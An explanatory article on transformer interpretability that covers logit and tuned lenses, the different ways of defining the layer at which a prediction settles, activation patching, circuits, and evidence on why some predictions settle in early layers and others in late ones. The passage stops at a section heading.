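# Why a transformer settles some predictions in early layers and others in late ones

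## How a prediction can be read before the last layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark, and the full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

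A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Every token goes through every layer, so a comma takes as much computation as the answer to a hard question. But researchers can turn the model's internal state after any layer into a provisional prediction, and these predictions stop changing at very different depths. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) show two positions in one passage where the largest GPT-2 ends up with "artist" as its top prediction. "Artist" ranks first from layer 25 onwards at the position after "wanted", but only from layer 40 at the position after "the".

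The fifteen-layer difference might arise because the harder case needs more of the same computation, because both cases get the same computation but one becomes readable sooner, or because different parts of the network handle the two cases. To choose between these explanations, we first need to know what "layer 25" and "layer 40" measure, which is less obvious than it looks.

### The residual stream

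The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. Each layer then changes that vector using two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one (never from later ones). The feed-forward block, also called the MLP, processes each position separately.

Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

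Write $h_l$ for the residual stream at one position after layer $l$, and $f_l$ for everything that layer $l$ computes. Then

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1}).$$

(Strictly, $f_l$ also depends on the streams at earlier positions, because of attention. The notation leaves that out.) Applying the rule over and over, from the starting vector $h_0$ to the last layer $L$, gives

$$h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + \dots + f_L(h_{L-1}).$$

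The final state $h_L$ is a sum, with one term for the original token and one for each layer. To turn it into a prediction, the model rescales it (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. This happens at every position in the text, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out, but a chat window shows only the prediction at the end.

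### The logit lens

Now stop the sum partway. For any intermediate layer $l$, the final scores are

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} f_k(h_{k-1})\Big).$$

Set the whole remaining sum to zero and what is left is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l).$$

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's own output step at an earlier layer, so it needs no training. The result is the probability distribution over the vocabulary that the model would output if all the remaining layers added nothing.

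The lens's readings need not make sense. nostalgebraist notes that one could build a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the lens would return garbage. Two features of transformers make this less likely. Each layer adds to its input, so the easy default is to leave the vector in the same coordinates. The usual training penalty on large weights also favours many small changes over a few big ones. On GPT-2, the readings are often nonsense in the first layers, but they then become words of roughly the right kind, followed by better guesses that close in on the final distribution.

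Predictions do not always emerge gradually, however. One of the post's examples is a text that ends by repeating an earlier phrase, "when people say plasma". Simply copying the earlier phrase would complete it. The model does predict "plasma", but the word ranks poorly until the very last layers, where it rises to the top. The intermediate state must have carried enough information to recover the word, but the lens did not show it. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses further on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

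### The tuned lens

Setting the remaining sum to zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Suppose the later layers always add roughly the same large vector, whatever the input. The final normalisation and unembedding then always receive that vector as part of their input, and the logit lens takes it away. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repair this by adding a learned constant vector $b_l$ in place of the zero. A second problem is that the same information may sit in different directions at different layers. The software documentation, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* (the names are those of the two research organisations behind it), describes the representations as possibly rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. So the method also learns a matrix $A_l$ that maps the coordinates of layer $l$ onto those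 that the unembedding expects:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

A matrix plus a constant is an affine map, and Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_l, b_l)$ the translator for layer $l$. The language model itself stays frozen. Only the translators learn, each one so as to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p_L \,\|\, q_l)\big], \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

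where $p_L$ is the model's final distribution, $q_l$ is the tuned lens's distribution at layer $l$, and the average runs over many positions in ordinary text. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every token, and it grows large when $q_l$ gives little probability to something that $p_L$ considers likely.

Each translator is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next word, so that it gains nothing from learning facts about language that the model lacks. Training takes little compute by the standards of the field. Each translator starts as the identity, which is equivalent to the plain logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Reusing the model's unembedding keeps the translator small. For the largest GPT-2, $A_l$ would have about 2.6 million entries, while training a new unembedding for each layer would require 80 million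 entries per layer.

The logit lens applies only machinery that the model already has, whereas the tuned lens adds an affine map that the model doesn't contain. The tuned lens therefore gives the best guess at the final output that an affine map can extract from layer $l$. If "Paris" ranks first at layer 10 under the tuned lens, then layer 10 holds enough information to predict that the model will output "Paris", but this doesn't show that the model has finished computing its answer by then. The two lenses can also give different layers for the same prediction, and on some model families the logit lens hardly works at all.

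### Three different things called "the layer"

Suppose a fixed lens gives a distribution $p_l$ at each layer $l$, and let $y$ be the token that ranks first at the last layer. There are at least three reasonable ways to define the layer where the model "reaches" $y$.

The first-arrival layer is the first layer at which $y$ ranks first:

$$\min\{\,l : \mathrm{top}(p_l) = y\,\}.$$

The settling layer is the earliest layer from which $y$ ranks first and keeps that rank to the end:

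$$\min\{\,l : \mathrm{top}(p_k) = y \text{ for every } k \ge l\,\}.$$

The third measure uses the whole distribution and not only its top token. It is the first layer whose distribution comes within a set distance $g$ of the final one:

$$\min\{\,l : D(p_l, p_L) \le g\,\}.$$

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for $D$. This is a symmetric measure based on KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two. Measured in bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

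A hypothetical eight-layer model shows how much these can differ. It is completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and its final distribution gives "Paris" a 90% probability. For simplicity, the remaining probability falls on different tokens at each layer.

| Layer | Top token | Probability of "Paris" | Divergence from final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 1% | 0.96 |
| 2 | Paris | 5% | 0.86 |
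| 3 | London | 10% | 0.77 |
| 4 | Paris | 20% | 0.62 |
| 5 | Paris | 30% | 0.51 |
| 6 | Paris | 60% | 0.27 |
| 7 | Paris | 80% | 0.15 |
| 8 | Paris | 90% | 0 |

"Paris" first becomes the top prediction at layer 2, is replaced by "London" at layer 3, and returns to stay at layer 4. With a threshold of 0.5, the distribution is not close to the final one until layer 6. So even with one forward pass and one lens, the layer at which the model predicts "Paris" can be 2, 4 or 6, depending on the criterion.

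The first-arrival layer can never be later than the settling layer. The layer given by the divergence measure can fall before or after either one, depending on $g$. It is layer 7 with $g = 0.25$, layer 5 with $g = 0.6$, and layer 3 with $g = 0.8$. The top token at layer 3 is "London", which is possible because the definition doesn't require the top token to be right.

All three measures are in use, but their names vary between papers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, mostly report the first-arrival layer, which they call the earliest crossing of rank 1, arguing that it tracks the minimum computation a token needs. They report the settling layer in an appendix and find the same qualitative pattern. Belrose and colleagues call the settling layer prediction depth, a term from earlier work on image classifiers, and Lioubashevski and colleagues call it the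 saturation layer. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about their own internals, calls it the decision depth. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, says a token settles at the layer from which the top token stays the same, but Chen and colleagues use "settling depth" for the divergence measure, with $g = 0.5$.

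The definition of settling in Chen and colleagues is also a little weaker than they suggest. They take the running minimum of the divergence over layers, "to enforce a strict notion of settling", and record the first layer where that minimum falls to $g$. This is always the first layer where the divergence itself falls to $g$. A later layer can push the distribution away again without changing the recorded depth, so in that respect the definition measures when the distribution first arrives, not when it settles.

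The definitions above all track the model's own final token, whether or not it is correct. *Darkness Visible* (2026) instead records the layer at which the correct next token first ranks highest, for 204,800 tokens in a twelve-layer model. Under the tuned lens, the correct token never ranks highest in 53% of cases, so there is no layer to record. It does in the other 47%, but the model's final accuracy is only 39%, so some tokens are given a "lock-in" layer for a prediction the model doesn't end up making.

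Lioubashevski and colleagues study what happens after saturation, so they sensibly keep only tokens that saturate within the first 85% of the layers. The average settling layer in such a sample would be earlier than in text in general.

### Testing what a state causes

A lens shows what someone can decode from a state, but the later layers may not use that information. Activation patching tests what they use by copying an internal state from one run into another. The example in Lincroft and colleagues takes three runs. The first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and saves the internal states. The second runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum run but overwrites the state at one layer and one position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that state was enough to carry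 the difference between the two prompts. In one of their demonstrations, the copied state comes from layer 20 at the word "Tower", where the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, yet the patched run outputs "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of copying. Denoising copies a state from a working run into a corrupted one and tests whether that state suffices to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted state into a working run and tests whether the original was necessary. If two components each produce the answer independently, corrupting either one alone changes nothing, so noising makes both look irrelevant. If the answer needs both, denoising one at a time finds nothing. Patching in either direction locates only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses a component that treats the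 Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower alike, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a set of inputs. To find one, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. They then test a candidate circuit by a large-scale version of patching. As *MechRL* (2026) describes it, they run the model on a normal input but give every edge outside the circuit its value from a corrupted run. The circuit is faithful if the next-token distribution barely changes. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also requires a circuit to be the minimal faithful subgraph, but Heimersheim and Nanda say that in practice people rarely claim to have found the smallest one. A faithful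 circuit can support the behaviour by itself, but the intact model may not depend on it, because other components may compensate when it is gone. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a second score, measured by corrupting the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the circuits for easy and hard inputs share few components, they might be two mechanisms or two samples from one redundant mechanism.

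### A hard input is not the same as an uncertain model

The difficulty of an input is a property of the problem, and there are several ways to measure it. One is to count hops, the facts that an answer has to chain together. For example, "the capital of France" takes one hop, and "the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands" takes two. Other measures are how rarely a fact or word occurs in text, difficulty ratings from people, and failure rates among people or models. Uncertainty is a property of a particular model on a particular input. It is usually measured by the entropy of the output distribution, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A model can be certain on a hard question, whether its answer is right or wrong.

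Entropy and difficulty are related, but only loosely. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that get it wrong, and compares this with signals from a single model on two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems. The average entropy of the tokens in a model's solution has a rank correlation with difficulty of only 0.26 on one set and 0.24 on the other. Inconsistency between answers to reworded versions of the same problem does much better, at 0.56 and 0.53. Among the problems the model solves, which are the relevant ones for comparing easy and hard routes to a right answer, the correlations for entropy fall to 0.13 and 0.15, making it nearly useless as a stand-in for difficulty. These are averages over whole solutions, so they don't settle whether entropy tracks difficulty at a single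 token. But *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) finds a mismatch there too. While a model writes out the solution to a hard problem, entropy is mostly near zero on the numbers, where a readout trained to estimate difficulty from the model's internal state gives higher values.

Measures of difficulty also differ from one another. In Bao and colleagues' data, failure rates among models correlate with human-derived difficulty at 0.35 and 0.54. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains simple linear readouts on a model's state before it begins to answer. They predict human difficulty much better (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predict the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) similarly gets 0.88 for competition problems rated by humans and 0.58 for school problems rated from models' attempts,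 though it notes that the model-based ratings may just be noisier.

A near-tie in the final distribution can make a prediction appear to settle late. Suppose the model gives "Paris" 41% and "London" 40%. A tiny change in the last layer can then swap the two, which makes the last layer the settling layer even if little else changed after the halfway point. Hard questions may therefore settle late because they take longer computation or because more of them end in near-ties. To tell these explanations apart, a study has to compare inputs on which the model ends up about equally sure.

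## Three accounts of why some predictions settle earlier

"The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" should both lead a model to "Austin". The Texas prompt needs one fact and the Dallas prompt needs two. Suppose that in a 32-layer model "Austin" settles at layer 4 for the Texas prompt and at layer 20 for the Dallas prompt (these numbers are invented). At least three accounts could explain the difference.

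According to the truncation account, the model answers the Texas prompt using only the first part of the mechanism it uses in full for the Dallas prompt. It has its answer to the Texas prompt at layer 4, and the other 28 layers add nothing important.

According to the fixed-depth account, the model runs the same computation over the same layers for both prompts, and "Austin" only becomes readable at an earlier layer for the Texas prompt. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that a forward pass has a fixed depth whatever the length of the input, so both prompts must pass through the same layers. But the account also makes the stronger claim that the late layers do the same work on both prompts.

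On the different-mechanism account, the model uses different components to produce "Austin" for each prompt. It may use a few early components to recall "Texas" and "Austin" as a familiar pair, and other components to find the state Dallas is in and then that state's capital.

### Four tests

| Test | Truncation | Fixed depth | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace what the late layers add | Changes the result for Dallas only | Changes the result for both | The components that matter differ, at any depth |
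| Remove the late layers | Texas keeps its answer and its full lead over rival tokens; Dallas fails | Both lose part of their lead | Depends on where each route runs |
| Compare the circuits | The Texas circuit is the early part of the Dallas circuit | Nearly the same circuit, late layers included | Little overlap, apart from general input and output handling |
| Put a state from a one-fact prompt into the Dallas run | Works, and the Dallas run finishes sooner | Works between matching layers | Fails until the routes arrive at the same kind of state |

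These tests are easy to get wrong. Patching the whole residual stream near the end of a run will nearly always change the answer, because the stream carries everything that earlier layers wrote, including any finished answer. Measuring what the late layers contribute requires swapping only what they add. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) shows how much the stream can differ from the layers' additions to it. In an idealised case where those additions are completely uncorrelated, its measure of how many distinct states the stream passes through stays below 2, however many layers there are. So a stream that barely seems to change is not evidence that the layers have stopped contributing.

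In the last test, both prompts have the answer "Austin", so a swap between them that still gives "Austin" proves very little. A better donor is "The capital of Georgia is". If a hidden state from that run makes the Dallas prompt output "Atlanta", then the later layers can use it. The experimenter also has to copy the hidden state from a layer where it identifies Georgia but doesn't yet contain "Atlanta". After that layer, the swap would copy the finished answer, which would work under any of the accounts.

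### Different settling layers from the same computation

It's tempting to read layer 4 and layer 20 as amounts of computation. Some simple arithmetic shows why that doesn't follow.

Suppose a rival token, say "Houston", starts 1.9 logits ahead of "Austin", and every layer adds a fixed amount $r$ to "Austin" while leaving "Houston" alone. After $n$ layers, the lead of "Austin" is

$$\text{lead}(n) = rn - 1.9.$$

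For the Texas prompt, let $r = 0.5$. "Austin" is 0.4 behind after layer 3 and 0.1 ahead after layer 4, so it settles at layer 4. For the Dallas prompt, let $r = 0.1$. The tokens are tied after layer 19, and "Austin" leads from layer 20. Both prompts still use all 32 layers in the same way, and nothing special happens at layer 4 or layer 20, so the fixed-depth account is true here by construction.

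When the last 16 layers are removed, the Texas prompt still gives "Austin", with a lead of 6.1, while the Dallas prompt gives "Houston", with a lead of 0.3. The truncation account predicts the same answers, but it also predicts that the Texas lead would hardly change, and in this example it drops from 14.1 to 6.1. An experiment that records only whether the answer stays the same therefore can't distinguish the two accounts.

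The two prompts also end with very different leads for "Austin", 14.1 and 1.3. If these were the only two tokens, "Austin" would get nearly 100% on the Texas prompt and 79% on the Dallas prompt. Comparing only inputs with the same final probability would rule out this example, but not the general problem. Suppose "Houston" starts 0.5 ahead on one prompt and 6 ahead on the other, and "Austin" gains about 0.14 per layer on the first and 0.31 on the second. "Austin" again settles at layers 4 and 20, but now finishes with a lead of about 4 on both prompts. It settles later on the second prompt because it starts further behind, even though it gains more per layer.

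Real layers don't add equal amounts. The final normalisation also rescales the scores by a common factor, which changes the size of a lead but not which token is ahead (setting aside a constant offset in some models). Something like the slow race does occur in looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) tests such models on expressions with more operations than those in their training data, and reports that on these harder expressions the leading token's margin grows more slowly and the output stays uncertain for more loops. But the hidden state also tends to change more from loop to loop, so the slower growth may not be due only to smaller updates of the same kind.

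### Do layers refine a single estimate?

In the race account, each layer gives a small push towards an answer. A similar idea predates the transformer and comes from residual networks, image classifiers in which each layer adds to its input, as in a transformer. Removing almost any layer of a residual network does little harm, and shuffling the layers of a 110-layer one raises its error only gradually. These results conflict with what had been the standard view, that each layer of a deep network builds a new and more abstract description from the one below, so that removing a layer should disrupt every layer above it. That does happen in VGG, a network without residual connections, where removing any layer raises the error on a ten-class task to about 90%, no better than guessing.

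Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that neighbouring layers refine estimates of the same features. If $A$ is the value a feature finally reaches and $a_k$ is the estimate after layer $k$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[a_k - A] = 0$$

at every layer, while the spread of the errors shrinks. They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four stages. The average error was close to zero in three stages, but in the last one the estimates ran too low. The spread shrank within every stage.

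Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason to expect refinement. Write $F(h)$ for what a layer adds to the state $h$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, the error that training reduces. When $F(h)$ is small,

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F(h)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F(h) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h).$$

Training lowers the loss, so it favours layers whose additions to the state point against the loss gradient, with each layer taking a small step that reduces the loss. In the image classifiers tested, the additions did point that way, most strongly in the later layers. In some networks, though, the early layers changed the state by up to twice its length, and removing them made performance collapse. The last few layers corrected the predictions for many borderline images, where a shift of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction.

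So even these networks seem to build features first and refine them afterwards. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds a similar trend in language models, where the additions of later layers shrink relative to the stream and point increasingly in its direction, with one main exception among the models it examines. But this evidence doesn't distinguish truncation from fixed depth. The two accounts differ on whether late layers make negligible additions for easy inputs, and the gradient argument concerns the direction of a layer's addition, not its size.

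*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the cosine between what one layer adds and what the next layer adds, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average was about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens. It should be zero or above if layers simply built on one another. For two additions of equal length, −0.2 means that the next layer cancels a fifth of what the previous one added. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

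They suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. For example, at the "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. In support, they found that the next layer opposes some directions almost completely and reinforces others, though they say they did not test the hypothesis itself. If it is right, an early top-ranked token may be a candidate that the next layer will remove, and a prediction may settle late because it goes through extra rounds of removal.

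*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives good evidence for a more mundane explanation, tracing the cancellation to the MLPs. In many recent models, each MLP neuron has a gate that controls how much of its input gets through. The usual gate functions dip slightly below zero, so a "closed" gate still lets through a small negative multiple of the input. Many neurons write in roughly the direction they read, so when closed they subtract a little of whatever is there. Across ten models with gated MLPs, this shrinks an average direction by 15% to 46%. The MLPs damp the previous layer's addition *less* than the same layer's addition from a different token, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were rejecting the previous layer's proposals.

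Dam and Gopalakrishnan also continued training a small Qwen model while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. This raised the average cosine from −0.184 to +0.021, whereas the same training with an unchanged gate function left it at −0.170. They also found a weaker effect in the original study's main model, where the cosine averaged −0.123 and only the strongest pairs of layers were near −0.2. So the cancellation is real, but it is weak evidence that layers correct each other's guesses. It does mean that the next layer may partly cancel what a layer adds to a token's score. If this affected "Austin" and "Houston" equally, their order would not change, but the effect varies widely between directions, and the MLPs amplify a fifth to a third of them.

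### Why composition needs depth, and how shortcuts avoid it

Refinement alone doesn't explain why the Dallas prompt is hard, because its steps have an order. Unless the model has memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, it can't look up the capital until something in the stream identifies Texas. All the heads in an attention block read the stream at the same time, so what one head finds can only be used in a later block. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a version of this limit for a single layer, which can't reliably compose two functions if their domain is larger than the layer's parameters.

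A chain of $k$ lookups often needs far fewer than $k$ layers. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task in which the model hops backwards through a string. One hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to the "b" after the previous "a", and a second hop from that "b" leads to "c".

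Every position can compute its own hop at the same time. In the next layer, each position can read the result stored at the position its hop leads to, which gives it two hops. Another layer gives four, then eight. Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, so 16 hops take six layers. The models they trained matched this closely, with four layers handling up to 4 hops, five up to 8, and six up to 16. Their proof that the depth must grow at least logarithmically depends on a widely used but unproved conjecture about parallel computing.

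*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses the same doubling to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. There is a path of at most eight steps from A to B if some midpoint can be reached from A in at most four steps and B can be reached from that midpoint in at most four, so each round doubles the path length the model can check. With about two million blank padding tokens to work in, the construction lets a 32-layer transformer handle graphs of up to 128 points. For regular languages, which cover tasks like tracking a state through a sequence of changes, 32 layers suffice for strings of 64 tokens. (The introduction gives 107, but the construction rounds the logarithm up, so 107 tokens would take 33 layers.) In the paper's experiments on a hard task of this kind, each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 extra layers, compared with 4 in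 the construction.

Doubling fails when positions can't prepare their links in advance. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, design a task in which each lookup also depends on information at the end of the text, which earlier positions can't see. They prove, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that $L$ layers can't compose $L$ such functions unless the model's width grows as a power of the text length $n$, while $L + 1$ layers can do it with a much smaller model. The result has little bearing on real models, because for two layers it rules out only those in which heads × head dimension × bits of precision is at most $n^{1/256}$, which is about 1.06 for a million tokens of text.

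The Dallas prompt differs from all of these tasks because the facts it needs are in the model's weights, not in the text. Yao, Du and colleagues (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, 2025) trained small models on invented facts about people, such as who is whose instructor, and found that the models looked up the intermediate people in turn, in successive layers. With three layers, accuracy was 96% on two-hop questions but only 55% on three-hop and 38% on four-hop ones.

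They also prove a lower bound. In a question like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, and a model that reads left to right has to process them without knowing whom they will apply to. Whatever it works out about the combined relation must reach the final positions through the attention heads, which carry a limited number of bits. The number of possible combined relations can grow exponentially with $k$, and this gives

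$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $p$ is the precision in bits, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the name. The bound is linear in $k$, but the constant makes it almost empty. For the 12-head, 768-wide model that they use, at 16 bits, it demands one layer for every 1.2 million hops. Their trained models are much better evidence than the theorem that hops take layers.

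The theorem also holds only for some sets of relations. If every relation leads back to the same person, any number of hops takes no work. Less trivially, a model could treat "capital of the state containing" as a single relation, or memorise the answer for well-known cities. Dallas is famous enough that the model could plausibly have memorised its answer, so we can't infer how many steps the model takes by counting the facts in a prompt.

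The truncation account has a problem if the model does take both steps. Suppose the model finds the state in layers 5 to 10 and the capital in layers 15 to 20. The two prompts then share the last part of the Dallas mechanism, since the first part finds a state, which doesn't help with the Texas prompt. If the model stores capitals only in layers 15 to 20, "Austin" can't settle at layer 4 on the Texas prompt. If it does settle there, an earlier layer must hold another copy of the fact or some other route to it. A looped transformer wouldn't need the second copy because it runs the same weights again, but a standard transformer has separate weights in every layer.

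### Several accounts can be true at once

All three accounts could be true of the same model. It could finish a common phrase early and make little use of the late layers, run two hard questions through the same layers at different rates, and answer a memorised question by a separate route. Averages hide such mixtures. For example, if removing the late layers halves the average lead on easy inputs, every input may have lost half its lead, or half the inputs may have lost all of theirs.

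Whether two routes count as different mechanisms also depends on the level of description. For example, the Texas prompt might use a copy of the capital lookup in layer 3, while the Dallas prompt uses another copy in layer 17. The prompts use different mechanisms if a mechanism is a set of components, but the same one if a mechanism is an algorithm, because both look up a state's capital.

Finding different circuits for two kinds of input does not prove that a model handles them by different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave models a simple copying task with either common or rare tokens, and the search algorithm returned different circuits for each. But connections found for only one kind of token also helped with the other, and internal states could be swapped between the two, so the circuits were apparently different samples from one redundant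 mechanism. The method can detect a real difference, since it found circuits that differed in both structure and function in small models trained to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another. But it works with connections between whole attention heads and MLPs, so common and rare tokens could still rely on different features inside the same component.

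## Which predictions settle early and which settle late

Most of the evidence about settling layers is observational. Researchers run a model on many inputs, record the layer at which each prediction settles, and look for what the early ones have in common. All three accounts predict that easy inputs tend to settle earlier, so these studies can't be used to choose between the accounts, but they do show which patterns the accounts have to explain.

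### Image classifiers

Measuring difficulty by the layer where a prediction settles comes from image recognition. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) used nearest neighbours instead of a lens. After each layer, they compared the network's internal state for an image with its states for the training images, found the 30 closest, and took a vote among their labels. An image's prediction depth is the first layer where this vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer.

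The study trained 250 copies of each of three architectures on each of four image sets, holding out a different random tenth of the images each time. In one of the architectures, predictions settled earliest on average for pictures of clothing, later for house numbers, later still for a ten-class set of small photographs (CIFAR-10), and latest for a similar set with 100 classes. The images whose predictions settled last were often confusing or mislabelled. The depth at which an image's prediction settled was fairly consistent between training runs and between architectures, so it depends partly on the image itself.

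Predictions that settled early were more likely to be right and more consistent across copies of the model. Nearly all the copies gave the same class to a held-out image whose prediction settled early, even if that class was wrong. Predictions that settled late often depended on the random seed and on which images the copy had trained on.

Images that settle early also tend to be learned early: the network's prediction for them stops changing sooner during training. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. A vote among a mislabelled image's neighbours gave its true class in the earlier layers and the false label only in later ones. During training, the network's own answers also changed from the true class to the false label. The memorised answers therefore settled late. We might expect the opposite for a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, which could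 let a language model skip a step. The difference may be that a false label conflicts with what the image looks like, while the memorised link gives the same answer as the longer route.

Depth also correlates strongly with the final margin, the gap between the two highest scores. Across CIFAR-10 test images the correlation was −0.70, so predictions with larger margins tended to settle earlier. This could be the near-tie problem again, with the last layers swapping two almost equal classes. To test whether margins matter, Baldock and colleagues trained a network without rewarding confidence. Its average margin was 0.0002, compared with 16 under ordinary training, and it separated the training images by class only in the last layers. But its accuracy on a two-class task also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the margin wasn't the only thing that had changed.

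The study's division of difficult images into three kinds is its most useful part for comparing mechanisms. An image's depth can differ a lot depending on whether the network has trained on it or has never seen it.

| Kind of image | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Examples among birds | Neighbours' votes for the held-out image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds | Right class throughout, with a growing majority |
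| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds flying against a blue sky | Wrong class throughout |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches | Right class at first, wrong class later |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs and rare types | Little agreement at first, then a moderate majority for a class that is sometimes right |

So a late settling layer can mean that the network slowly gathered support for an answer, or that it had a different answer and dropped it. An average depth doesn't distinguish between these cases. The table also shows why a hard input can settle early. A bird that looks like an aeroplane is hard to classify correctly, but its wrong classification settles early.

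For the 100 clearest examples of "ambiguous unless the label is given", the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right only 25% of the time. The way these examples were selected, which requires knowing the labels, nearly guarantees this result. They have a low depth in training, which means that the early votes already match the true label, and a high depth when held out, which means that the final prediction disagrees with some of the earlier votes.

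### Settling and learning in a language model

Belrose and colleagues repeated the comparison with learning speed on Pythia 12B, an open language model with 143 evenly spaced saved copies from its training. For each question in eleven tasks, they found the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed. They also used each lens to find the settling layer in the finished model, and computed the rank correlation between that layer and the training step.

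| Task | What it asks | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 0.577 | 0.500 | 69.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.547 | 0.485 | 32.4% |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from exams | 0.498 | 0.277 | 21.4% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another (three options) | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
| PiQA | Everyday physical know-how | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
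| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.585 | −0.340 | 0.381 (F1 score) |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another (two options) | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.530 | 0.505 | 91.9% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 0.555 | 0.292 | 64.7% |
| WinoGrande | Which of two things a sentence refers to | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% |

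With the tuned lens, the correlation is positive on all eleven tasks, and it is stronger than with the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, the correlation is negative with the logit lens.

I would expect a correlation of about 0.5 if late settling were related to difficulty, but the study counts an answer as "learned" once it stops changing during training, whether or not it is right. On LogiQA, Pythia gets 21.4% right, no better than guessing among four options, yet the correlation is still 0.498. The model hasn't learned to answer these questions, so something else must connect the two measures there. Near-ties are a plausible explanation, since a small change can swap the top two options, whether it comes late in training or in the last layers.

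### Saturation events

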